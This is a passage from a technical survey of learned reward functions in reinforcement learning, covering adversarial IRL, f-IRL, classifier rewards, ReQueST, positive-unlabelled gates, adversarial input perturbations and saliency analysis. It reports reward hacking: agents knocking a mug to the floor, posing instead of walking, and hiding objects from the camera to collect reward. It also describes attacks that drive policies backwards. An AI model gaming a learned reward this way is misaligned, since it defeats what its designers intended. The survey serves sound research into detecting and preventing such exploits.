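They then moved to continuous control. In a maze, the expert had to go round a wall on the left to reach the goal, and the new agent had to go round on the right. Only the agent trained with state-only AIRL reached the goal consistently. Agents trained on the other rewards tried to follow the old path, which was now blocked. In a harder test, the demonstrations came from a four-legged "ant" running forwards, and the new agent's two front legs were shrunk and disabled. It learned to turn and crawl with its hind legs,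 a gait that appears nowhere in the demonstrations. Its return, averaged over five runs, was 130.3, compared with −58.8 for the policy that GAIL had learned on the healthy ant, so the learned reward transferred better than the policy. An agent trained directly on the ground-truth reward reached 315.5, and the AIRL agent earned about 41% of that.

Removing actions from the reward also lowered performance in the original environment. On HalfCheetah, state-only AIRL scored 892, while the unrestricted version scored 1,840 and the expert scored 1,811. Fu and colleagues used the unrestricted version for their main imitation comparisons, where transfer didn't matter, so the best imitation results and the transfer results come from different rewards.

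### f-IRL and the first clean retraining results

Three years later, Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020), in *f-IRL*, kept the discriminator but stopped using it as the reward. In their method, f-IRL, the reward is a separate network $r_\theta(s)$ with weights θ. The agent trains on it, a discriminator compares the agent's states with the expert's, and the ratio D/(1 − D) gives an estimate of $\rho_E/\rho_\theta$, where $\rho_\theta$ is the share of time that the agent trained on $r_\theta$ spends in each state. The algorithm then changes θ to reduce the mismatch L between the two distributions, using the gradient

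$$\nabla_\theta L = \frac{1}{\alpha T}\,\mathrm{cov}\!\left(\sum_t h\!\left(\frac{\rho_E(s_t)}{\rho_\theta(s_t)}\right),\ \sum_t \nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_t)\right)$$

T is the episode length, α is the weight on the bonus for varied actions, and the covariance is taken over the agent's trajectories. The function h is unrelated to the h in AIRL. It falls as the ratio rises, and for one common measure of mismatch it equals minus the ratio. Each update therefore raises the reward along trajectories with many states that the expert visits more often than the agent does.

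Unlike in GAIL, the learned reward keeps its shape at convergence. When the agent matches the expert, the ratio is 1 everywhere, so h is constant and its covariance with anything is zero. The updates to the reward then stop.

Ni and colleagues then ran the frozen-reward test on rewards learned from a single expert trajectory per task. They also tried maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, an older method that raises the reward on the expert's states and lowers it on the agent's. The table gives each agent's return as a fraction of the expert's. The f-IRL figures average three versions of the method.

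| Reward and agent | Hopper | Walker | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f-IRL, agent trained alongside the reward | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| f-IRL, new agent | 0.93 | 0.88 | 1.02 | 0.82 |
| Maximum entropy, agent trained alongside the reward | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Maximum entropy, new agent | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| AIRL as Ni and colleagues ran it, agent trained alongside the reward | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
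| AIRL as Ni and colleagues ran it, new agent | not run | not run | −0.03 | not run |

The new agents for the two successful methods did about as well as the originals, and rather better on the ant. They showed no sign of the collapse that Ibarz and colleagues saw in Hero, where the predicted return rose while the score fell. The older method passed as easily as f-IRL, so the result probably comes more from what the two methods share than from the new gradient. Both fit one lasting reward function to states alone. Ni and colleagues also limited the reward network's output to between −10 and 10 and penalised large weights, which prevents the runaway extrapolation that unrestricted piecewise linear networks allow.

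The test was still mild. The new agents, the old agents and the experts all used soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that learns from stored past experience and adds a bonus for varied actions. Nobody tried a stronger optimiser or searched for states where the learned reward was too high. Experiments from 2022 onwards on rewards learned from comparisons gave less favourable results.

On the ant with disabled legs, f-IRL averaged 141.1 and the maximum entropy method 145.5, compared with the 130.3 Fu and colleagues had reported for AIRL. All three are less than half of the 315.5 reached with the true reward. f-IRL's best single run with more demonstrations scored 232.5, which isn't comparable with the averages. Ni and colleagues also list a score of −29.9 for GAIL on this task, but that is its score from Fu and colleagues' maze.

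### The argument over AIRL

Ni and colleagues' version of AIRL failed even at imitation on three of the four tasks, despite "tremendous tuning". It also never matched the published result on the disabled ant, so they copied the number from the original paper.

Ni and colleagues also disputed the theory behind AIRL, which Fu and colleagues had derived as a way to carry out maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The derivation reweights samples from the current policy as if they came from the best policy for the current reward, but Ni and colleagues showed that the weights are correct only once the policy matches the expert. Until then the method may be optimising something else. They added that a fully trained discriminator makes f depend on the current policy, which a reusable reward shouldn't do. This dependence disappears at exact convergence, where Fu and colleagues' proof applies,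 so how much it matters in practice depends on how close real training gets to that point.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defended AIRL by blaming the learning algorithm. Critics had often replaced the original trust region algorithm with SAC for efficiency. Zhang and colleagues found that SAC makes AIRL better at imitation and worse at recovering a reward. According to their theorem, the recovered reward then contains an extra term,

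$$\gamma\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi(a'|s')\right]$$

which is the expected log-probability of the policy's next action. This depends on the policy, and so on the environment in which the policy trained.

Their remedy is to learn the reward with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which lacks SAC's built-in bonus, and then train the new agent with SAC. They tested this on three transfers between mazes, one to the disabled ant, and one to an ant with legs twice as long. Over five random seeds, the combination came close to an agent trained on the true reward, while rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly. Because a reward that changes with its agent could be good at one point in training and bad at another, Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the result depended on when they froze the reward. They took six saved versions from the last million steps of training in the maze and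 six in the ant task, and all of them worked. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recommends the same combination for a different reason, that PPO learns only from the current policy's behaviour and so avoids a mismatch with older data.

The reply only partly answers Ni and colleagues. It may explain why their AIRL reward was useless to a new agent on HalfCheetah, but not why their version also failed to imitate, since SAC is supposed to help with imitation. Zhang and colleagues attribute such failures to an overfitting discriminator. They updated the policy several times for each discriminator step, whereas Ni and colleagues alternated single updates. The theoretical contrast between PPO and SAC is also weaker than it appears, because the reward that AIRL passes to any learning algorithm is f − log π, which Fu and colleagues' own derivation shows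 already includes a bonus for varied actions.

Zhang and colleagues also found a gap in the decomposability condition. In their three-state example, chance moves the agent from the middle state to any of the three with equal probability, and the two outer states have no exit. All the states are linked, so the condition holds. But the agent can't influence which outer state it reaches, so no method could learn from its behaviour which one is better. They propose a replacement, rank(P − I) = |S| − 1, where P is the matrix of probabilities of moving between states under the expert's policy, I is the identity matrix and |S| is the number of states. This excludes their example but not the chessboard, where the bonus on black squares still goes undetected. On a board of two squares, the rows of P − I are (−1, 1) and (1, −1), so the rank is 1, as required. Zhang and colleagues concede that nobody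 can check the rank on a real robot, because its dynamics are unknown.

### Classifiers that a policy can fool

Photographing a finished task is much easier than operating the robot to demonstrate it, and a classifier trained on such photographs can supply the reward. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, used log p as the reward, where p is the classifier's probability that a camera image shows success. The reward is −4.6 when p is 0.01, −0.69 when p is 0.5, and 0 when p is 1.

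The weakness is in the failure examples. Suppose the task is to push a mug onto a coaster, and every failure photograph shows the mug at its starting place on the left of the table. The classifier can separate the two sets perfectly by checking for a mug on the left. During training, the robot knocks the mug to the floor. No photograph in either set looked like that, and the classifier may well put p near 1. Because log p can't exceed 0, this false success earns about as much reward as a real one and is easier to achieve, so reinforcement learning settles on it. Singh and colleagues conclude that a fixed set of failures prevents this only if it covers the whole space of states, which nobody can photograph in advance.

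Variational inverse control with events (VICE), an earlier method that Singh and colleagues built on, collects failures automatically by treating every state that the current policy visits as a negative example. It uses AIRL's form of discriminator, so that f comes to represent the log-probability of success. If the policy starts producing images of the floor, those images go into the failure set and their reward drops. But VICE has no way to check whether a new kind of state counts as success, so it relies entirely on the success examples it starts with. With camera images, it usually needed around 50,000 examples and millions of steps of practice.

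Singh and colleagues added a person who answers yes or no. At fixed intervals, the system finds the image with the highest p since the last question and asks whether it shows success. Christiano and colleagues' system instead picked clips on which several reward models disagreed. Singh and colleagues tried asking about the images that the classifier was least sure of, but this worked poorly. They needed to remove false successes, not make the classifier accurate everywhere. False successes have high p by definition, and the policy is trained to reach images with high p.

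They tested the idea on a physical seven-joint arm that saw only small camera images. For each task, the robot had 80 photographs of success, 25 to 75 questions, and 90 minutes to four hours of practice. The table gives success rates over ten trials.

| Task | Fixed classifier | Questions only | VICE only | VICE with questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
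| Drape a cloth over a box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book into a gap on a shelf | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

The fixed classifier failed in every trial, so exploitation also happened outside simulators. Ten trials are few, since a policy that works 80% of the time would succeed in every trial in about one set of ten in nine, but luck doesn't explain the difference between 0% and 100%. For the cloth, Singh and colleagues also wrote a reward by hand, based on the distance between the gripper and its target. The gripper went straight to the target and the cloth didn't drape, so the reward missed the task even though it measured the distance perfectly.

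These scores come from policies trained while the classifier was still changing. Singh and colleagues didn't freeze the finished classifier and train a second robot on it. Their results show that a few dozen well-chosen answers can keep one policy from exploiting the classifier, but not that the final classifier is a sound reward. In 2026, researchers were still testing how well image-based rewards hold up on physical robots.

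### When the agent's successes count as failures

VICE and GAIL both treat everything the agent does as a negative example, including its successes. Few of these labels are wrong early in training, when the agent rarely succeeds. Later, the discriminator has to separate the expert's successes from the agent's, and it may rely on irrelevant differences such as the lighting. The reward then falls towards its minimum whatever the agent does.

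In *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, Xu and Denil (2019) discuss this alongside the opposite error, in which a model gives spuriously high rewards outside its training data. They called such errors reward delusions, a name still in use. To address both problems, they proposed treating the agent's behaviour as unlabelled data containing both successes and failures.

A classifier can learn from such a mixture if the designer supplies η, the fraction of it that consists of successes. Let P be the known successes and U the unlabelled agent states. Let $R^1$ be the classifier's average loss on a set when the correct answer is "success", and $R^0$ its average loss when the correct answer is "failure". Labelling all of U as failure gives a loss made up of two parts: η times the loss on the hidden successes, and 1 − η times the loss on the real failures. The hidden successes should look like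 P, so subtracting $\eta R^0(P)$ leaves the part due to real failures. The full loss is

$$\eta R^1(P) + \max\left(-\beta,\ R^0(U) - \eta R^0(P)\right)$$

The loss on real failures can't be negative, but a large network can push the estimate below zero by memorising P. The maximum stops the estimate from falling more than a small tolerance β below zero.

Suppose half of the agent's states are successes and a nearly perfect classifier gives 0.99 to successes and 0.01 to failures. If every agent state counts as a failure, as in GAIL, each success adds a loss of −log 0.01 = 4.61 and each failure adds 0.01, for an average of 2.31. The classifier can reduce that average only by finding some way to give the agent's successes lower scores. With the correction, the term becomes 2.31 − 0.5 × 4.61, which is almost zero, so a correct classifier can reduce its loss very little by using irrelevant details.

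For a reward model fitted to labelled states, Xu and Denil used the same loss to train a gate:

$$\hat r(s) = [D(s) > 0.5]\; r(s)$$

The bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The positive examples for D are the states on which the reward model was fitted, and the unlabelled ones come from the agent. D therefore estimates whether the reward model is reliable in a given state, and the agent gets zero reward where it isn't. In the track example from the beginning, with labels only up to x = 1 and the model "reward = x", a good gate would close soon after x = 1, so the agent would stop near there instead of going on to 10. The method needs rewards that are never negative. If the fitted rewards on the track were all below zero, a closed gate would give a higher reward than any labelled state, and the agent would go to the region that the gate was meant to keep it out of.

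Xu and Denil tested the gate in simulation on a walking figure and on a robot arm that had to lift a toy banana or stack one cube on another. The reward models took camera images as input, and their labels came from the ground-truth reward on trajectories collected throughout an expert's training, from random movement to mastery. Xu and Denil then froze the reward model and trained a new agent on it, over five runs.

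Without a gate, the agents exploited the reward in all three tasks. The walker struck a walking pose and stood still. The lifting arm dropped the banana but kept its high reward because the gripper had moved out of the camera's view, and the stacking arm blocked the camera so that no cube was visible. This resembles the case of the simulated hand that misled OpenAI's raters, but here the labels were correct and the error was in the model. The labels lacked examples in which the gripper or cubes were out of sight. They did cover skilled behaviour as well as early blundering, so the usual explanation, that data collection stopped too soon, doesn't fit.

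Taking the lowest prediction from several reward models helped the walker at first, but its performance later fell because none of the models was reliable in the states it reached. A gate that treated all agent states as unreliable worked for the walker but did less well on the arm tasks, because it overfitted and withheld reward that the agent had earned. Agents trained with the positive-unlabelled gate did about as well on lifting as agents trained on the ground-truth reward, and they also learned to stack. Their lifting performance stayed near-optimal when Xu and Denil changed the shapes of the other objects on the table between labelling and training.

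The same loss improved GAIL. On the lifting task, Xu and Denil tracked how each discriminator classified held-out expert demonstrations. As training went on, the ordinary discriminator classified fewer and fewer of them as successes, though it still classified its training demonstrations correctly. The corrected discriminator classified both sets as successes throughout. Policies trained with it came close to the expert on lifting. On stacking, they did much better than ordinary GAIL but were not optimal.

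The weak point is η, whose true value rises as the agent improves. Xu and Denil kept it fixed and chose it by search. On the lifting task, 0.5 worked best, while lower values made the discriminator reject everything and higher values made it accept everything. Choosing η would be much harder on a real robot with no ground-truth reward. The gate also can't distinguish a delusion from good behaviour that nobody labelled, since both lie outside the data. This did little harm here because the labels included an expert's work. If the labels covered only mediocre behaviour, the gate would withhold reward from an agent that had found something better.

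## 2019 to 2020: Searching for overrated behaviour and perturbing the inputs

Singh and colleagues' system showed a person the images its classifier rated highest, but only from those the robot had already recorded, so a fault in the reward stayed hidden until the robot acted on it. Around 2020, researchers began looking for such faults without waiting for an agent to run into them. Some constructed behaviour that a reward model might overrate, and others altered the model's inputs and watched its output.

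### How ReQueST builds its questions

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, had a program make up behaviour that no agent had carried out, so that a user could judge it in advance. Their algorithm is called ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimisation). It starts from a generative model of trajectories, which can produce new trajectories and estimate how likely any given one is:

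$$p(\tau) \propto p(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

The first factor describes starting states. The others form a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. Unlabelled recordings of random behaviour are enough to fit both.

The reward model is an ensemble of classifiers that sort each step into good, unsafe or neutral. Each class has a fixed reward, and the predicted reward is the average of these rewards, weighted by the ensemble's predicted class probabilities. In the navigation task below, the rewards are 1 for good, −10 for unsafe and 0 for neutral, so a step with a predicted 90% chance of being good and 10% chance of being unsafe gets 0.9 − 1 = −0.1.

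The program then searches for trajectories to show the user. It runs a separate search for each of four objectives J(τ):

- Uncertainty: how far the individual classifiers' probabilities lie from the ensemble's average, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.
- High reward: the total predicted reward. This search looks for reward delusions, because some of the trajectories that the model rates highest may be bad.
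- Low reward: the same total with its sign reversed, which collects examples of unsafe behaviour that an ordinary agent would rarely produce.
- Novelty: the distance from the trajectories that already have labels.

Each objective competes with a realism term:

$$\tau_{\text{query}} = \arg\max_\tau \; J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

The user labels every step of the four resulting trajectories, and the program refits the classifiers to all the labels so far. This cycle repeats until the user is satisfied with the trajectories the searches produce.

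The weight λ controls how far a search can move from familiar behaviour. In the track example from the beginning, the model's reward is x and the true reward peaks at x = 1. Suppose the generative model is a normal distribution over positions with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The high-reward search then maximises x − λ(x − 1)²/2, which has its maximum at x = 1 + 1/λ. With λ = 10 the search stops at 1.1, where the true reward is only 0.1 below its peak and a person would hardly notice a fault. With λ = 1 it stops at 2, and with λ = 0 it runs to the end of the track at 10, where the fault is obvious.

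### Navigation, Car Racing and the weight on realism

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST with simulated users, programs that labelled each step using the ground-truth reward. In the two-dimensional navigation task, an agent moves around a square with a goal region towards the lower left and a trap towards the upper right. The agent starts in the lower left corner during reward learning. In the final test it starts in the upper right and has to get around the trap to reach the goal.

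The experiment compared ReQueST with two baselines that could collect feedback only on real behaviour from the training environment. One followed the current reward model, much as Christiano and colleagues' sampler did, and the other acted at random. Starting from the lower left, both rarely went near the trap, and their reward models recognised no unsafe states. The resulting agents got caught in the trap 75% of the time and never reached the goal. ReQueST's reward model classified every unsafe state correctly, and its agent never entered the trap in training or in the test.

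They also measured false positives, the share of neutral or unsafe states that the model classified as good. The initial demonstrations contained neutral states in the lower left and good states further up and to the right, inside the goal. From these the model extrapolated that moving even further up and right was better still, the same error as "reward = x" but in two dimensions. The first searches for high-reward states went to the upper right corner, where the simulated user labelled the states neutral, and later searches settled inside the goal. ReQueST drove the false-positive rate down, while the baselines continued to make the error.

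The percentages make this result look more impressive than it is, because the task favoured ReQueST. Each navigation query was a single step from the starting corner to any point the search chose, with λ = 0. The agent's top speed is 0.01 per step, so it would need at least 142 steps to cross the diagonal, which a query could cross in one. Reddy and colleagues also gave ReQueST a dynamics model that they wrote by hand. A baseline that could ask about random points anywhere on the map learned more slowly than ReQueST but no longer had the handicap of never seeing the trap. Removing only the high-reward search did not hurt performance in navigation, so the other three searches were enough to correct the extrapolation. When the agent started from the same corner in the test as in training, ReQueST did no better than the baselines and sometimes worse.

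Car Racing is harder because the state is an overhead image of a car on a track. Driving onto new road is good, leaving the road is unsafe, and driving over road already covered is neutral. Reddy and colleagues learned the dynamics model from random driving. ReQueST again beat both baselines, whose questions were repetitive and rarely showed the car off the road. It also clearly beat random trajectories from the same dynamics model. Leaving out the search for low-reward trajectories hurt most here, because the classifiers then saw few examples of the car off the road.

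The best setting of λ differed by task. The third task, MNIST, is classifying handwritten digits. Its queries are synthetic images and involve no sequence of actions.

| Task | Difference between training and test | Best λ |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | trained on 5 to 9, tested on 0 to 4 | intermediate |
| 2D navigation | opposite starting corners | 0 (compared only with ∞) |
| Car Racing | none | ∞ |

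λ = ∞ means that the search chooses only actions and the dynamics model computes every state that follows. This setting was nearly necessary in Car Racing, because when the search could choose states directly, even a heavy weight on realism produced videos that made too little sense for a person to label usefully. The pattern in the table is intuitive. Unrealistic questions help when the test will contain states that the training environment doesn't, so a designer has to guess how much future conditions will differ from training before choosing λ.

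The finished reward model received no further labels while the agent planned with it, so these tests come close to a frozen-reward test. The main difference is that a planner chose the actions, not a newly trained policy network. The planner and the searches used the same dynamics model, so neither would have found an exploit that the dynamics model could not represent.

### The same search with human raters

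*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) replaced the simulated users with contractors and the simple games with a three-dimensional arena. The agent sees through a first-person camera, and its task is to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate, without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena to supply data for the dynamics model. Contractors spent another 10 hours on reward sketches, which are curves drawn with a mouse to show how good each moment of a clip is. The first 500 sketches covered random trajectories from the dynamics model, and the next 200 covered trajectories optimised for the highest or lowest predicted reward.

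The ReQueST agent ate two of the three apples on average. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent, trained on the true reward, ate all three but fell off the edge more than 900 times before it learned not to. ReQueST cut the number of falls in training by a factor of 3 to 20, and the contractors caused all the remaining falls by mistake while exploring. Learning the required dynamics model had become practical, at least for one small arena, although it took sixteen times as many hours of human work as learning the reward.

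Searching for high-reward behaviour exposes places where the model's rewards differ from the rater's, so it could not correct a problem caused by the rating instructions. The contractors had instructions to give higher rewards as the agent got closer to an apple, so the best policy under a perfectly fitted reward would be to stand next to an apple and never eat it. Rahtz and colleagues fixed this with a hand-written bonus, given when the predicted reward was high and then suddenly dropped, as it does when an apple disappears.

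### Perturbing one input

Searching over whole trajectories is expensive. A cheaper test starts from one real input and measures how far a small change can move the predicted reward. Researchers who attack image classifiers often use the fast gradient sign method, which Tekgul, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, discuss in the setting of reinforcement learning. It moves every input by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction increases the classifier's error. With a reward model, the predicted reward takes the place of the error:

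$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x \hat r(x)\right), \qquad \hat r(x') - \hat r(x) \approx \varepsilon \sum_i \left|\frac{\partial \hat r}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

Suppose a reward model for HalfCheetah has a correct slope of 1 for forward speed and small spurious slopes of 0.05 or −0.05 for the other 16 observations. If each observation shifts by ε = 0.1 in the direction that raises the predicted reward, the change in speed adds 0.1 and the other changes add 16 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.08. Only the 0.08 is an error, because a cheetah running 0.1 faster should receive 0.1 more reward. Random noise of the same size would barely reveal this error, because its positive and negative effects mostly cancel, typically leaving about 0.02.

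The gap between the effects of the gradient method and random noise grows with the number of inputs. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers. If the reward model has a slope of 0.001 for each and ε is 0.01, the gradient method changes the predicted reward by 0.12 and random noise changes it by about 0.001. A reward model that reads images can therefore pass a test with random noise and still have large errors close to every image in its training data. A neural network's slopes change with the input, so stronger attacks take several small steps, recompute the gradient each time and keep the total change within ε.

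### The policy's observations and the reward model's input

Most attacks of this kind in control tasks have a different target. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) introduced small test-time changes to what a trained policy observes, which make it choose bad actions. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave this setting a formal definition, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. An adversary ν replaces the state s with a nearby state ν(s), chosen from a permitted set B(s). The value of a policy π under attack is then

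$$\tilde V(s) = \sum_a \pi(a\mid \nu(s)) \sum_{s'} p(s'\mid s,a)\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde V(s')\right]$$

Only the policy receives the altered state, while the dynamics p and the reward R still use the true state s. Similarly, a car whose satellite navigation is a few metres off may steer into a wall, but its motion and the damage from the crash still depend on its real position.

Perturbing the observations can affect a policy drastically. In a follow-up, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained the adversary by reinforcement learning, using the negative of the victim's reward as its reward. The table gives average returns over 50 episodes for policies trained with PPO on the simulator's true reward. The "2020 attack" column shows returns under the strongest attack from the 2020 paper.

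| Task | No attack | Random noise | 2020 attack | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 2,101 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 | 3,007 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 5,261 | 268 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 5,486 | 489 | −660 |

The negative scores mean that the adversary made the ant and the cheetah run backwards. The attack changed each observation by at most 0.15 on a normalised scale.

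These numbers don't measure reward quality, because the reward was perfect throughout. The 2021 paper shows this more clearly in a small grid world without a neural network. The agent has the exact optimal policy, yet an adversary that can shift its observed position by one square repeatedly sends it into traps. The fault lies in the policy's reliance on accurate observations, but someone who saw only the bad behaviour might blame the reward.

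The attacks provide only indirect evidence about reward models. Policy networks can be very steep in a few directions, so a reward network that reads the same observations could be too. But a policy and a reward are different functions, and the true reward for HalfCheetah is close to linear, so a network that fitted it well everywhere would have modest slopes. Reward networks would have to be tested directly to settle the question.

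Even specialists can easily confuse the two targets. Some earlier attacks looked for a nearby state with a low predicted value V, a learned estimate of future return, and showed it to the policy. The 2020 paper points out that V measures the value of being in the false state, not the value of taking, in the true state, the action that the false state provokes. Consistent with this, the value-based attack didn't lower the return at all on the Humanoid task, while the strongest attack cut it from 5,271 to 884. In *RAT*, Bai, Liu and colleagues (2024) fitted a reward model to preferences, as Christiano and colleagues had. They used it to define what the attacker wants a victim agent to do, and then perturbed the victim's observations. Although the method includes a learned reward, the perturbation isn't aimed at it.

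*Disturbing Reinforcement Learning Agents with Corrupted Rewards* (2021) divides attacks into those on the perceived state, the chosen action and the reward. Its reward attacks change the reward value the environment returns during training. An ordinary simulator computes that value from the true state. An attacker can perturb the input to a learned reward function only when such a function has replaced the simulator's reward.

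### Few direct attacks on control rewards

Published attacks on the input of a learned control reward are scarce even in 2026. *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) benchmarks attacks on four agents that use world models, which are networks that predict how an environment will respond to actions. It covers 20 control tasks and five attack objectives. Two objectives target the policy, and the other three target the predicted value, the internal state and the predicted dynamics. None targets the predicted reward. Direct attacks on reward models do exist for language models, and *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also trains the reward model on the responses that fooled it.

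The closest equivalent in control is an experiment in *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026). Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues used r2Dreamer, a world model with its own learned reward function, on three simulated tasks. For each sample, they took a real image, a target image from a different state, and an action sequence suited to each. They changed every pixel of the real image by at most 16/255, about 6% of its range, so that the model's encoder, the network that compresses images, produced nearly the same output as for the target image. They then had the world model predict the return of both action sequences.

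On Reacher, the sequence that suited the real state had a predicted return of 18.64 before the attack, and the other sequence had 6.03. With the altered image, the predicted returns were 2.60 and 11.11, which reversed the ranking. The ranking reversed in 90% of samples on Reacher, 63% on a cart-pole task and 77% on a walking task. After Rathbun and colleagues retrained the encoder to give altered images the same output as clean ones, the rates fell to 15%, 13% and 7%.

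A program that used this reward to choose between two plans would have chosen the wrong one. The reward function may not have been at fault, though, because the attack works on the encoder. The reward function then scores the wrong state, and may score that state correctly. Rathbun and colleagues prove that no later component can repair this, because if the encoder gives two different states the same output, later components cannot distinguish them. The same argument applies to a reward model built on somebody else's image encoder. The attacker needed full access to the network's weights.

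### Which perturbed states matter

An altered input can raise a reward model's output without affecting training, because during reinforcement learning the model scores only states that the agent visits. An overrated state matters for training only if it is reachable, meaning that some policy can produce it from an allowed starting point. An arm moving around a table can't brighten some pixels of the wall behind it by 6% and darken their neighbours, but it can move its gripper in front of the camera. The stacking arm of Xu and Denil did this, which ruined the policy and changed the pixels far more than any small-ε attack could.

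Perturbations can also make joint angles and velocities inconsistent. The sign method changes each of HalfCheetah's 17 observations independently, so a knee's angle can show it bending further at every step while its velocity shows it straightening. Faulty sensors could produce such readings, so the test is fair for a policy that has to cope with them, but it shows little about what an agent could exploit in training.

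Searching over actions removes this problem. Rahtz and colleagues computed the gradient of the predicted reward backwards through the dynamics model, and adjusted the actions instead of the states. For a reward two steps ahead, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial \hat r(s_2)}{\partial a_0} = \frac{\partial \hat r}{\partial s_2}\,\frac{\partial s_2}{\partial s_1}\,\frac{\partial s_1}{\partial a_0}$$

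where s₁ and s₂ are the states that follow the starting state s₀. If no action can move the state in the direction that the reward model overrates, the product is zero and the search leaves that direction alone. ReQueST's realism term is a softer version, which makes impossible states expensive but doesn't rule them out.

A search over actions can also be too strict. At ReQueST's top speed of 0.01 per step, a 50-step search from one corner of the navigation square covers at most a distance of 0.5. It would miss a false reward in the far corner, which an agent with 1,000 steps could easily reach. A learned dynamics model adds further errors, particularly for skilled movements that random exploration never produced. A state matters if any policy can reach it, even if the current one does not.

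Training is likely to exploit a reachable error only if doing so yields more total predicted reward than good behaviour. Suppose good behaviour earns a predicted reward of 1 per step, or 100 over a 100-step episode, and an agent needs 20 steps without reward to reach a state that the model overrates at 5. If the agent can pass through that state only once, it collects 5 and does better to behave well. If it can stay there, it collects 80 × 5 = 400, and training will probably find this behaviour.

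These conditions explain why the tests of visual reward models on robots in 2026 relied so much on training. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) optimised a policy against each reward model, so every failure it found was one that a policy could reach. Researchers in 2026 also tested such models with perturbed inputs, for example by paraphrasing the written instruction.

### Rewards that rely on the wrong features

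Researchers can also alter inputs to find out what a reward model computes. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, argue that interpreting a reward model can be easier than interpreting a policy, much as a passenger in an unfamiliar city can know that the driver is going to the airport without being able to predict the turns. Examining the reward directly also avoids having to work out whether an agent failed because its reward was bad or because it learned badly.

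Michaud and colleagues mainly used saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input that affect the output most. For small images, they took the gradient of the predicted reward with respect to each pixel. For games, they blurred one region at a time and recorded how much the prediction changed. They then tested the resulting guesses with inputs they had edited by hand. They had fitted the reward models directly to the ground-truth reward on an expert's behaviour, which is easier than fitting them to comparisons.

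In one environment, an agent on an 11-by-11 grid must reach a goal block in the top left or bottom right corner. The true reward is 1 when the agent covers the block and 0 otherwise. The reward model received the images before and after each move. A correct program would find the goal in the first image and check in the second whether the agent is there, but saliency maps showed that the model used almost nothing from the first. Michaud and colleagues guessed that it only checked whether a goal block was visible in the second image and output 1 if not, since an agent standing on the block hides it.

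Three edited images confirmed the guess. With the goal block deleted and the agent somewhere else, the predicted reward was close to 1 when it should have been 0. With two goal blocks and the agent on one of them, it was close to 0 when it should have been 1. With many blocks, it was strongly negative.

Michaud and colleagues then trained new agents in a version of the environment with a goal block in each corner. The model's predictions were wrong almost everywhere, yet its agents did about as well as agents trained on the true reward. The edited images suggest why. The predicted reward falls with each visible block, so an agent on one block sees one fewer and gets about 0, while an agent elsewhere gets slightly less than 0. Reaching a goal therefore still gave the highest predicted reward. They describe a change that would break this, which is to add an object that removes all the goal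 blocks when the agent touches it. An agent trained on the learned reward would go to that object and get a true return of 0.

The Atari experiments gave a similar result. In Breakout, the model relied mostly on the ball. In Seaquest, it relied on the score display, which changes at the same moment as the reward, so the model could detect the change without understanding the game. The Breakout display updates one step late, so it did not help the model. When Michaud and colleagues removed the display, the Breakout predictions stayed the same and the Seaquest predictions became much noisier. They also trained policies with PPO on the true reward and on the learned one, with and without the display.

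| Game | Score display | Return, trained on true reward | Return, trained on learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | shown | 360.3 | 141.9 |
| Breakout | removed | 258.5 | 90.1 |
| Seaquest | shown | 1,746.0 | 712.0 |
| Seaquest | removed | 934.0 | 540.0 |

When the learned reward in Seaquest lost the feature it depended on most, its policy's return fell by 24%. The same change reduced the return of the agent trained on the true reward by 47%, although the true reward didn't depend on the display. In Breakout, the learned reward relied on the right feature but still produced policies with less than half the return of those trained on the true reward. There is a single figure for each condition, but these results don't suggest that the saliency maps had identified the worse reward.

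Michaud and colleagues attribute this to saliency treating all changes in the output as equally important, when only changes that alter which behaviour comes out best affect the policy. Multiplying every reward by 100 changes every prediction without changing any decision, while swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states may barely change the predictions but completely change the policy. The maps therefore raise many false alarms, and Michaud and colleagues warn that they can also miss real problems and leave an engineer overconfident. They suggest building on measures of distance between rewards that ignore harmless differences, such as the potential terms that AIRL tried to remove, but those measures require the true reward for comparison, which nobody has outside a simulator. Researchers still found saliency maps useful for explaining a failure once an agent had produced it,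 as in a later study of a simulated robot that feeds a person.

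## 2022 to 2025: Accurate reward models that produce bad policies

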